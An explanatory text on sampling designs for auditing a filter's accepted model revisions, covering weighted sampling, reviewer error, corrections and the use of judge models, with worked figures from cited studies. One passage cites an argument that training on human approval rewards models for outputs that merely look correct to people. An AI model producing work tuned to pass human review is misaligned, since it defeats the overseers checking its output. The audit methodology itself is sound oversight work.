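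Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, give a formal model of the quantity that such audits estimate. Transaction i has a recorded value M_i, and a share f_i of that value is wrong. If π_i is the transaction's share of the total recorded value, the share of all money that is wrong is

m* = Σ π_i × f_i.

A transaction that the auditor selects with probability q_i contributes f_i × π_i/q_i to the estimate. If the auditor selects transactions in proportion to their value, q_i equals π_i, so each weight π_i/q_i is 1 and the estimate is the average of f_i over the selected transactions.

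For revisions, a developer can replace the recorded value with a harm weight and set f to 1 for a bad revision and 0 for a good one. For example, the weights could be 1 for an ordinary revision, 5 for a borderline one and 20 for a high-risk one.

| Category | Total weight | Weight of bad revisions | Reviews out of 600, in proportion to weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 400 | 188 |
| Borderline | 75,000 | 1,500 | 177 |
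| High-risk | 100,000 | 6,000 | 235 |
| All | 255,000 | 7,900 | 600 |

The harm-weighted rate is 7,900 out of 255,000, or 3.1%, and high-risk revisions account for three-quarters of it. Selecting revisions in proportion to harm estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Allocating reviews in proportion to the number of revisions in each category (480, 90 and 30) raises the standard error to 1.8 points, because most of the harm is in the category with the fewest reviews. The best allocation therefore depends on which rate the developer wants to know. The auditor can estimate both rates from the same sample if each revision's chance of selection is recorded.

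The comparison with money is limited because an invoice has a recorded value, while someone has to choose the harm weights. Raising the high-risk weight from 20 to 100 would increase the harm-weighted rate from 3.1% to 4.9% on the same data. A developer should therefore fix the weights before the audit and also publish the unweighted rate.

The weight also has to be known before anyone reads the revision. Shekhar and colleagues assume that a company can't lose more than a transaction's recorded value, so f_i never exceeds 1. But the harm from a revision can far exceed its weight of 1 if the classifier labels the request as ordinary and the answer contains a dangerous instruction.

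Sampling by weight can also miss items with very small weights. Invoices recorded at zero have no chance of selection under monetary-unit sampling, and the European Commission puts them in a separate population. No category of revisions should have a weight so low that the auditor hardly ever reads it.

### The SynthAVE audit

*SynthAVE* shows how reweighting works in a published audit. The dataset has 12,726 machine-written product descriptions in four languages. Each description comes with a claim, such as that the product is silver, and a label for whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven language models, each given three prompts, formed a panel of 21 judges that checked every label. The developers accepted the 11,310 labels that matched the panel's majority vote, and an expert decided the other 1,416.

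In the audit of 400 accepted labels, all 12 errors were among the 300 labels on which the panel had been divided (a 4.0% error rate), and none were among the 100 unanimous ones. If both groups had the same error rate, all 12 errors would fall in the divided group only about 3% of the time, so unanimous labels are probably more reliable.

Divided votes made up 75% of the sample but only 59.2% of the accepted labels, so the paper reweights the raw error rate of 3.0%:

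0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%.

Accepted labels make up 88.9% of the dataset. If the expert was right about all the others, 97.9% of the released labels are correct. The paper gives a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0%.

This interval is too narrow because it includes the uncertainty in the 12 errors out of 300 but is calculated as if the error rate among unanimous labels were exactly zero. By the rule of three, 0 errors in 100 is compatible with a rate as high as about 3%, so up to about 140 of the roughly 4,600 unanimous labels could be wrong. That alone would raise the error rate of the whole dataset from 2.1% to 3.2%.

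An interval that covers both groups must allow for errors in each. If the auditor splits the 5% chance of a wrong bound between the groups, the upper bounds on the error rate are 3.6% for unanimous labels and 6.9% for divided ones. Together they imply an accuracy of at least 95.1%, compared with the published lower limit of 96.7%. This figure is cautious because both error rates are unlikely to be at their limits. If the auditor had read 299 unanimous labels and found no errors, the bound for that group would have fallen to 1%.

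The unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than 21 independent judgements would be, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The paper calculates that the panel is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. An error that all seven models share would be in the unanimous group, where the audit covered only 100 labels.

A second annotator relabelled all 400 without seeing the panel's vote or the first expert's answers. According to the paper, this annotator overturned 5 labels, all in the divided group, and disagreed with the first expert on 5. But the first expert overturned 12 labels, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7, and the reported figures can't all be right.

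The discrepancy affects the estimate. With 5 errors in the divided group, the same weighting gives an accuracy of 99.1%, just above the top of the published interval. If instead the annotators disagreed on only 5 labels, the second annotator must have overturned between 7 and 17. If all of these were in the divided group, the accuracy would be between 97.0% and 98.8%. Most of the labels are correct either way, but the audit doesn't establish their accuracy to within a percentage point.

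If the six labels that the first expert was unsure about also count as errors, the error rate of the released labels rises to at least 3.2%.

### Pilot samples and the danger of a clean start

Neyman allocation depends on the rates the audit is supposed to measure. Auditors can read a small pilot sample from each category, estimate the standard deviations and use them to divide the remaining reviews. The EU rules allow auditors to plan with a pilot, past results or professional judgement.

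Using a pilot to set Neyman allocation can fail badly when bad items are rare. If a category's pilot contains no bad revisions, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman's formula gives it no further reviews. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, describes the same failure in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. If every participant in one group has the same yes-or-no outcome in the pilot, the formula assigns nobody to that group in the main experiment.

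Suppose an auditor reads a pilot sample of 20 revisions from each category of the example pool, and reads no more from any category whose sample contains no bad revisions. The high-risk sample contains none 29% of the time, in which case the category that most needs attention gets no further review. The ordinary sample contains none about 90% of the time, although that category has 400 of the 1,000 bad revisions.

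If only the ordinary category's pilot sample is clean, the formula divides the other 540 reviews between the borderline and high-risk categories. The ordinary category's estimated rate stays at zero, so the estimate for the whole pool is about 0.6% instead of the true 1%. The usual formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.9%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate.

In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split, however large the main experiment is. This happens when the groups are about equally variable, or when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the variation, as with rare bad revisions.

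Yamin compared the rules in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the average loss of precision from Neyman allocation was infinite in six of nine settings, because the formula sometimes left a group empty. Balanced allocation, which does not use the pilot, gave a variance at most 5.6% above that of the best possible allocation.

His solution for two groups is to calculate a confidence interval for each standard deviation and put its midpoint into Neyman's formula. The same method can keep a category of revisions from losing all its reviews after a clean pilot. After 20 clean reviews, the exact interval for the rate runs from 0% to 16.8%, so the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.37. The midpoint is 0.19, and the category keeps a substantial share of the reviews. If all three pilots are clean, the three midpoints are equal and the formula gives proportional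 allocation.

Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations for a total budget of n, or about 70 out of 600. That advice is for two-group experiments, and 70 reviews spread over three categories would often contain no bad ordinary revisions. The possible gain is also small, because even if the rates were known exactly, Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error in the example only from 0.40 to 0.36 points. A pilot is still useful for testing the written standard, but a rough guess at the rates is usually enough to divide the reviews among the categories.

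### Adjusting the allocation during the audit

An adaptive method updates the allocation after every review. In the method of Morikawa and colleagues, also called TS-Neyman, the auditor starts with at least two reviews per category. One more review in category h would reduce the variance of the overall estimate by an amount proportional to

N_h² × S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)),

where S_h is the category's standard deviation and n_h is the number of reviews so far. If the standard deviations were known, always choosing the category with the largest value would give the best possible allocation.

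The true values are unknown, so the program keeps a range of plausible values for each category and draws one at random from each range every time it chooses a category to review. A category with few reviews has a wide range, so the program sometimes draws a high value and selects that category again, even if its first reviews found no problems.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pool of 100,000 items in five categories, with error rates from 2% to 35%. They also used real online comments to estimate how often a fixed classifier was wrong. The table shows the ratio of each method's average squared error to that of Neyman allocation using the true rates, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 reviews. A value of 2 means twice the squared error of Neyman allocation.

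| Method | Simulated pool | Real comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman allocation | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Updating after every review, without random draws | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

The methods in the last two rows treat early estimates as correct. On the real comments, both fell further behind as the budget grew, because extra reviews kept going to the wrong categories. With 2,000 reviews, the best allocation assigned 703 to the comments the classifier was least confident about. TS-Neyman assigned them 695, and the version without random draws 1,506.

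These tests support TS-Neyman for moderately common errors, but the lowest error rate in either was about 2%, whereas the ordinary category in the example has a rate of 0.5%. Very small pilots can still distort the early choices, according to the paper. Like a sequential plan, the method also needs each verdict before the auditor selects the next revision. Equal allocation needs no updating, and its squared error was never more than 1.5 times that of the best allocation.

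Liu and colleagues avoid a pilot by using a cheaper model to predict which questions another model will get wrong. The cheaper model answers each question ten times, and the program sorts the questions into five categories by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then divides the human labels in proportion to

N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + δ),

where p_h measures how consistent the cheaper model's answers are in category h, and δ is a constant offset of 0.75. Without the offset, a category in which the cheaper model always gives the same answer would get almost no labels, even if those answers were consistently wrong.

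Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform random sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. In one comparison, its squared error was 83.7% of that from uniform sampling, close to the 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true rates. The figure was 91.4% for proportional allocation and 90.9% for equal allocation.

A developer would need a different offset for rare errors. The square root can't exceed 0.5, and in the example pool it is between 0.07 and 0.24, so adding 0.75 would make the categories look almost equally variable. The 600 reviews would then divide into 469, 96 and 35, which is close to proportional allocation.

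Methods that minimise the error of one overall rate can leave small categories with few reviews, so Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number for each category. The EU rules require at least three items in each randomly sampled category. In the example pool, where 6% of high-risk revisions are bad, a sample of three would contain no bad revisions 83% of the time. The detection formula gives a more useful minimum of 49 reviews, which provides a 95% chance of finding at least one bad revision at that rate.

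## What if the human reviewers make mistakes?

The minimum of 49 high-risk reviews is enough only if reviewers recognise every bad revision they read. In practice, they miss some bad revisions and flag some good ones. Sensitivity is the share of bad revisions that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of good revisions that the reviewer leaves unflagged. If sensitivity is 80%, the minimum rises to 61 reviews.

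### Missed errors enlarge the sample

To detect a bad revision, an auditor has to draw it and a reviewer has to recognise it. With a sensitivity of Se, each review does both with probability p × Se, so this product replaces p in the detection formula:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × Se).

| Share of the pool that is bad | Reviews at 100% sensitivity | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
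| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

When reviewers miss some bad revisions, the upper bound on the share of bad revisions must be divided by the fraction they catch. If reviewers flag none of 300 revisions, the bound is 1% for perfect reviewers, 1.2% for reviewers who catch 80% of bad revisions and 2% for those who catch half.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for missed flaws when they planned their audits. They looked for flaws in tests of AI agents by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes a clean sample of 59 transcripts with perfect graders, about 75 with people who catch 80% of flaws, and 119 with a judge model that catches 50%. For a limit of 2.5%, they give 99 transcripts for perfect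 graders and 199 for the judge model, but those figures fit a limit of 3%. A limit of 2.5% takes 119 and 239.

The calculation requires a value for sensitivity, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare because only truly bad items can be used to measure it. With 100 confirmed bad items, the margin of error is at most 10 percentage points. Mohl and colleagues set that target and noted that reaching it would require reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% were flawed. In a pool where 1% of revisions are bad, it would require reading 10,000, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

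To find flawed transcripts faster, the researchers stratified their sample by benchmark and by whether a judge model had flagged the transcript, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They then applied inverse-probability weighting. The table shows how well one judge model, GPT-5.4, found the flaws that human graders confirmed.

| Type of flaw | Transcripts graded by people | Confirmed flaws | Judge's sensitivity, unweighted | Weighted, with 95% interval |
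|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 333 | 62 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 20 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Task open to guessing | 79 | 19 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 167 | 10 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

Even with this design, no type of flaw reached 100 confirmed cases. The weights also matter a great deal. For unclear answer formats, the judge caught 14 of the 20 confirmed flaws, or 70%. But each of the six it missed represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read, so weighting lowered the estimated share caught to 25%.

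These figures compare the judge with human graders, so they don't measure how many flaws the graders missed. Mohl and colleagues warn that the graders may have missed some flaws without anyone noticing. The graders could also see the judge's output, which may have biased their grades towards the judge's.

### False alarms matter more when errors are rare

Suppose 1% of a pool is bad, and reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. In a sample of 1,000 revisions, they flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 20 of the 990 good ones. They flag about 2.8% of the sample, and 71% of their flags are wrong. If 20% of the pool were bad, the same reviewers would flag 17.6%, and only 9% of their flags would be wrong.

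False alarms and missed errors both distort pass rules. When reviewers read 390 revisions and the plan allows seven bad ones, a pool with a 1% error rate would pass 96% of the time if the reviewers made no mistakes. With these reviewers, it passes only 15% of the time. With reviewers who raise no false alarms but miss a fifth of the errors, a pool with a 3% error rate passes 28% of the time instead of 10%.

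If the auditor knows the reviewers' error rates, the true rate can be recovered from the share they flag. With a specificity of Sp, the flagged share is

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works equally well for a judge model's flags. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078/0.78, or 1%.

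The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the auditor rarely knows exactly. In the table, the flagged share is fixed at 2.78% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected bad-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 97% | −0.3% |
| 97.5% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 2.3% |

A wrong value for sensitivity does less harm. Assuming 60% instead of 80% changes the result from 1.0% to 1.3%.

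An auditor could measure specificity, the share of good revisions that reviewers correctly pass, by giving reviewers revisions already known to be good. If the reviewers wrongly flag 4 of 200, the estimate is 98%, but the exact interval runs from 95.0% to 99.5%. The corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. Narrowing the margin on specificity to half a percentage point would take about 3,000 known good revisions, which is more work than most audits involve.

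The correction magnifies chance variation even if both error rates are known exactly. With 1,500 reviews and a true rate of 1%, the margin is ±0.5 points for perfect reviewers and ±1.1 points for these reviewers.

Removing the false alarms usually takes less work than correcting for them. In a sample of 1,500, the reviewers flag about 42 revisions, and rechecking those 42 more carefully takes a small fraction of the original reading time. If the recheck clears every good revision among them, specificity is effectively 100%, the corrected rate is the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity, and the margin falls to ±0.6 points. Mohl and colleagues assume a specificity of 100% in their planning because several graders check each apparent flaw. Rechecking the flags does not find bad revisions that nobody flagged.

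### How often reviewers are wrong

Some of the best measurements of reviewer accuracy on a reading task come from medicine, where researchers compiling a systematic review screen thousands of abstracts to find the few relevant studies. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three earlier studies in which reviewers, ranging from students to experienced screeners, had a sensitivity between 47% and 90% and a specificity between 73% and 100%.

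Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, compared individual decisions with the final lists of 25 reviews and found that 10.8% of the decisions were wrong. The error rate ranged from about 6% to 21% across medical fields.

Model answers may be harder to judge than abstracts because they can be fluent and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without producing an error message. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

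The experiment in *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to measuring sensitivity and specificity. Twelve experts with teaching experience checked a judge model's scores for 12 teaching videos. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Although the experts were told that the model could be wrong, they caught only 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct scores. If 1% of the revisions in a pool were bad, reviewers with those error rates would flag about 10% of the pool, and 96% of their flags would be wrong. Scoring a video is a vaguer task than checking a dose, so these rates may not carry over to revisions.

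*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval rewards a model for work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people overlook. The paper does not measure this, but the effect would be stronger for revisions if the filter also favours answers that look right. Testing reviewers on obvious errors would then overestimate the share of bad revisions they catch in the accepted pool.

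### Does rarity itself cause misses?

In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Both professionals and novices showed the effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

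Those studies used medical images, luggage scans, objects, shapes and letters. Evidence on reading is thinner and mixed. In a simulated office task, people who handled 300 emails were more likely to let an attack succeed when attacks made up only 1% of the messages. But false alarms rose in an experiment described in Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats*, in which volunteers read about scientific studies and judged whether they were ethical. As unethical studies became rare, the volunteers began to call innocuous ones unethical.

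Feedback may explain part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. They also cite classification experiments in which rarity led to more misses with feedback and more false alarms without it. Reviewers of revisions seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so an audit of harmfulness may resemble the ethics experiment. Looking for one wrong number in a long answer is closer to visual search. Auditors therefore can't assume that rarity always biases reviewers in the same direction, so they have to measure misses and recheck flagged items.

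Reviewers' expectations can affect their judgments even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blocks of images. The students knew what share of each block was cancerous but received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. It would be sensible not to tell reviewers what bad-acceptance rate the developer expects.

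### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

If two people read every revision independently, one can catch what the other misses. The table shows the effect for 1,000 revisions, 10 of them bad, when each reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Bad revisions flagged | Good revisions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 20 |
| Either reviewer flags it | 9.6 | 39 |
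| Both reviewers flag it | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Either flags it, then an adjudicator who makes no mistakes decides | 9.6 | 0 |

Counting a revision as bad only when both reviewers flag it nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of the bad revisions. Sending everything that either reviewer flags to a third person keeps the sensitivity gained by using two reviewers. In a randomised trial of abstract screening, one reviewer caught 86.6% of relevant studies and two caught 97.5%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. Two reviewers whose mistakes were fully independent would have caught 98.2%, so double reading worked almost as well as it could.

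Adding reviewers helps less if the same errors fool everyone. If a fifth of the bad revisions look right to every reviewer and the rest are obvious, sensitivity is 80% whether there is one reviewer or ten. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on double reading in visual search as mixed. Majority voting can even lead to more misses, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely when each person is more likely than not to miss a target. In the cell experiment, Epping and colleagues found that at 10% prevalence, a majority of seven people missed more cancerous cells than one person did on average.

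Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time and find no errors. The two reviewers in the table would agree on 96% of revisions, mainly because nearly all revisions are good and both reviewers leave most of those unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa is a warning sign, but reviewers who make the same mistakes can still have a high kappa. In *EduPanel*, all 12 experts accepted a video's explanation as essentially correct even though it placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. In abstract screening, Wang and colleagues could not count the relevant studies that both reviewers had excluded, because those studies dropped out of the process.

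Disagreement, like that between the two annotators of *SynthAVE*, is more informative, because at least one reviewer must be wrong or the standard must be unclear. Judgements of harm and quality seem especially prone to disagreement. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that annotators had labelled similar texts differently in datasets of toxic language. The experts in *EduPanel* reached only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. An adjudicator can settle each case, but if many disagreements have the same cause, the developer should rewrite the standard.

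### Hiding the filter's verdict

A reviewer who sees that the filter approved a revision, and why, may defer to it. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) avoided this by hiding a language model's labels and reasons from the human reviewer who audited it. The model read research abstracts, identified the variables used in each study and judged whether privacy laws covered them. The reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 records from a corpus of 19,405, and saw the source text, the variable's name and the legal passages for each.

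The audit found large errors. At the last step, the reviewer confirmed 79% of the cases that the model had confidently labelled as regulated. After also allowing for mistakes at earlier steps, Veskoukis and Kalles cut the total from 2,329 to about 967. Blinding made the reviewer less likely to copy the model, but it didn't prevent the reviewer's own mistakes. The paper describes a single reviewer and doesn't report that person's sensitivity or specificity.

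Their sample also included records that the model had screened out, so the reviewer couldn't assume that the model had judged a record relevant just because it was in the sample. In an audit of an accepted pool, reviewers who know where the sample came from also know that every revision in it was accepted. To hide the verdict, the auditor has to mix in some rejected revisions and leave them out when calculating the bad-acceptance rate.

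Seeing a model's opinion can sometimes help reviewers. After the experts in *EduPanel* saw the judge's genuine scores and explanations, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Part of that gain may come from the reference scores, which a researcher had set after reading the model's comments. Against references made without AI, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points. The experts' agreement with one another also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50, but their judgments were no longer independent because they had all read the same opinion. An auditor can get independent first verdicts and still benefit from the filter's reasons by recording each reviewer's blind verdict, then showing the reasons and recording any change.

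### Planting known bad revisions

Auditors can measure reviewers' sensitivity by hiding known bad revisions in the sample. If reviewers flag 40 of 50, their sensitivity is 80%, with an exact interval of 66% to 90%. If they also find nothing wrong in 300 real revisions, the upper bound on the bad-acceptance rate is 1.8%, compared with 1% if reviewers caught every bad revision. The 1.8% comes from splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the upper bound on the flag rate and the lower limit on sensitivity.

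Planted bad revisions must be as hard to recognise as real ones. Errors from earlier audits are convenient, but they are probably easier than average to spot because reviewers have already caught them once. An auditor can instead introduce subtle faults into good revisions, though someone has to check that the results are really bad. *EduPanel* discarded 8 of its 34 altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. Mohl and colleagues tried to create artificial flaws by giving some agents the correct answer, but the agents often did the task honestly anyway, so the transcripts rarely showed a clear flaw.

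Planted items also change how people review. In a letter-search task, Becker and colleagues mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told participants afterwards where it was. These trials made participants better at finding rare targets, but only the kinds that had been planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, participants became no better at finding Os. Planting items with wrong doses may therefore leave reviewers just as likely to miss evasive answers, and little can be inferred from how well they catch wrong doses about how well they catch evasive answers.

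Epping and colleagues studied workers on a commercial labelling platform who were checking images of cells for cancer. Some images had known answers and were used to give the workers feedback. When the share of cancerous cells among these images was raised from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells in those other images stayed at 20%. This trade-off is often worthwhile in an audit, because an adjudicator can recheck flagged items but never sees the missed ones.

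### A rule for "unsure"

Reviewers will be unsure about some revisions, and how an auditor counts those can change the result more than sampling error does. Mohl and colleagues had people grade transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects the result), with 1 for inconclusive evidence. In one set of 298 transcripts, 32 (11%) had a clear flaw. Counting the inconclusive ones would have raised the total to 63 (21%).

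The rule for unresolved cases should suit the audit's purpose. To support a claim that the bad-acceptance rate is low, the cautious choice is to count every unresolved case as bad. Veskoukis and Kalles instructed their model to label ambiguous cases "not regulated", which was cautious because they wanted to avoid overstating how much data the law covers. The same default in a safety audit would count doubtful revisions as good.

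Fixing the rule in advance prevents auditors from choosing one that gives the count they want, but it doesn't make the doubtful verdicts more accurate. Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no retains more information. In the platform experiment by Epping and colleagues, combined yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells when 20% of the feedback images were cancerous. Combined probabilities, adjusted using the images with known answers, missed about 9% and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. That method needs several readers per item and a large set of known answers, which few audits of long revisions could provide.

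## Can a judge model reduce the number of human reviews?

A judge model can mark all 100,000 revisions in the example pool at little cost, but some of its marks will be wrong. An auditor can measure the judge's error rates on revisions that people have labelled, then use its marks in place of human verdicts. The auditor can also keep the human verdicts and use the judge's marks to adjust the estimate, or use the marks to choose which revisions people read.

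These uses differ greatly in value. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the good revisions in the pool and 30% of the bad ones, and flags the rest.

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,950 | 700 | 5,650 | 12.4% |
| Not flagged | 94,050 | 300 | 94,350 | 0.32% |
| All | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

Using this judge to replace human verdicts takes about 12 times as many human labels as reviewing revisions directly. Using it to adjust the estimate reduces the number of labels needed by about 8%, and using it to choose what people read can reduce the number by about 48%.

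### Replacing human verdicts

The judge flags 5.65% of the pool, more than five times the true rate of 1%, so its raw count can't be used as an estimate on its own. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rate if the auditor knows the judge's error rates: (0.0565 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 1%. But people have to label revisions to measure those error rates, a step called calibration.

As with human reviewers, a small error in the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate changes the corrected rate a great deal, so calibration needs a large sample. To know the bad-acceptance rate to within half a percentage point, the auditor must know the false-alarm rate to within about a third of a point, which takes about 17,000 good revisions. Direct review reaches the same precision with about 1,500 revisions.

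Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the exact comparison. Let g and b be the shares of good and bad items, and let s and r be the shares of each that the judge passes. If the judge marks an unlimited number of items for free, the number of human labels that calibration needs, divided by the number that direct review needs, is

[g√(s(1 − s)) + b√(r(1 − r))]² / [gb(s − r)²].

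In the example this is 0.2203²/(0.0099 × 0.65²), or 11.6. Matching 1,500 direct reviews would take about 17,400 labels.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes an ideal mix of calibration items in which about one in 48 is bad. Finding the roughly 360 bad revisions for that mix would take about 36,000 random reviews. A random sample of 17,600 accepted revisions would calibrate the judge equally well, but counting the bad revisions in that sample would give the rate to within 0.15 points without the judge.

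A better judge that still passes 30% of bad revisions would save labels only if it flagged fewer than about 0.4% of the good ones. The main obstacle is that bad revisions are rare. If they made up 30% of the pool, the original judge would save about 5% of the labels.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using 8,000 text-only questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. On each benchmark, eight models answered the questions and each judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Calibration needed fewer human labels than direct review in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. These benchmarks also favour a judge more than a well-filtered pool would, because wrong answers are common in them.

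Accuracy was a poor guide to which judges would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would require four times as many labels as direct review. The pair that saved the most labels was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where the judge was 89% accurate and would reduce the labels needed by 31%. When most answers are correct, a judge that passes nearly everything has high accuracy even though it barely separates good answers from bad.

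Running the judge model also costs money. Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost for each of the six favourable pairs to save money overall, and the thresholds ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

### Adjusting the human estimate

Prediction-powered inference keeps the human sample as the basis of the estimate and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky draw. Let h be the share of the human sample that is bad, f the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and F the share of the whole pool that it flags. The estimate is

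h + λ(F − f),

where λ sets how strongly the judge's marks count. Suppose people find 17 bad revisions in a sample of 1,500, or 1.13%, and the judge flags 100 of the 1,500, or 6.67%. It flags only 5.65% of the pool, so the sample probably contains too many suspicious revisions. With λ = 0.12, the estimate falls to 1.01%.

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version called PPI++ picks the value that minimises the variance. For a random sample from a large pool that the judge has marked in full, the variance of the estimate is

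[p(1 − p) + λ²F(1 − F) − 2λJp(1 − p)]/n,

where p is the true bad-acceptance rate, n is the number of human labels and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.65. The first term is the variance of direct review. The minimum is at λ = Jp(1 − p)/(F(1 − F)), which is 0.12 in the example, and it leaves 92.2% of the original variance. The saving is therefore 7.8%. With λ = 1, the variance is five times that of direct review, because the estimate then takes on most of the noise from the judge's false alarms.

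The same formula covers calibrated replacement. If the auditor measures the judge's error rates on a random sample from the pool, the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals h + λ(F − f) with λ = 1/J, or 1.54. With that λ, the variance formula gives 11.7 times the variance of direct review, which matches the earlier result.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses the tuned adjustment to plan sample sizes. If direct review would need n* human labels and the correlation between the judge's marks and human verdicts is ρ, the judge can't reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²), however many items it marks. In one of the paper's examples, where n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, 65 human labels are enough if the judge marks 2,000 items.

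Such a high correlation is hard to reach when errors are rare. In the example pool, ρ² is only 0.078, so the judge reduces the labels needed from 1,500 to about 1,380. Even a judge that caught every bad revision would need to flag fewer than 1% of the good ones to halve the number of labels, and fewer than about 0.4% for ρ² to reach 0.7. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the judge caught all the bad revisions instead of 70%, the saving would rise from about 8% to 16%. If it still caught 70% but cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the saving would be 28%.

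### Choosing what people read

The auditor can also treat flagged and unflagged revisions as two strata and combine the results with the usual weights. If each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size, the saving is again 7.8%. The savings match because both methods correct for a sample with too many or too few flagged revisions, which is all that a yes-or-no mark from the judge can contribute to a random sample.

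The larger saving comes from reading flagged revisions more often. The standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.329 among flagged revisions and 0.056 among the others. Multiplying each by its group's share of the pool gives 0.0565 × 0.329 = 0.0186 and 0.9435 × 0.056 = 0.0531. Neyman allocation divides the reviews in proportion to these products, so flagged revisions get 26% of the reviews although they make up less than 6% of the pool. The variance per review is then the square of the products' sum, 0.0717² = 0.00515. This is 52% of the 0.0099 for direct review, so the same precision takes 48% fewer reviews.

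| Use of the judge | Human labels needed to match 1,500 direct reviews |
|---|---|
| Calibrated replacement | about 17,400 |
| Adjustment with λ = 1 | about 7,600 |
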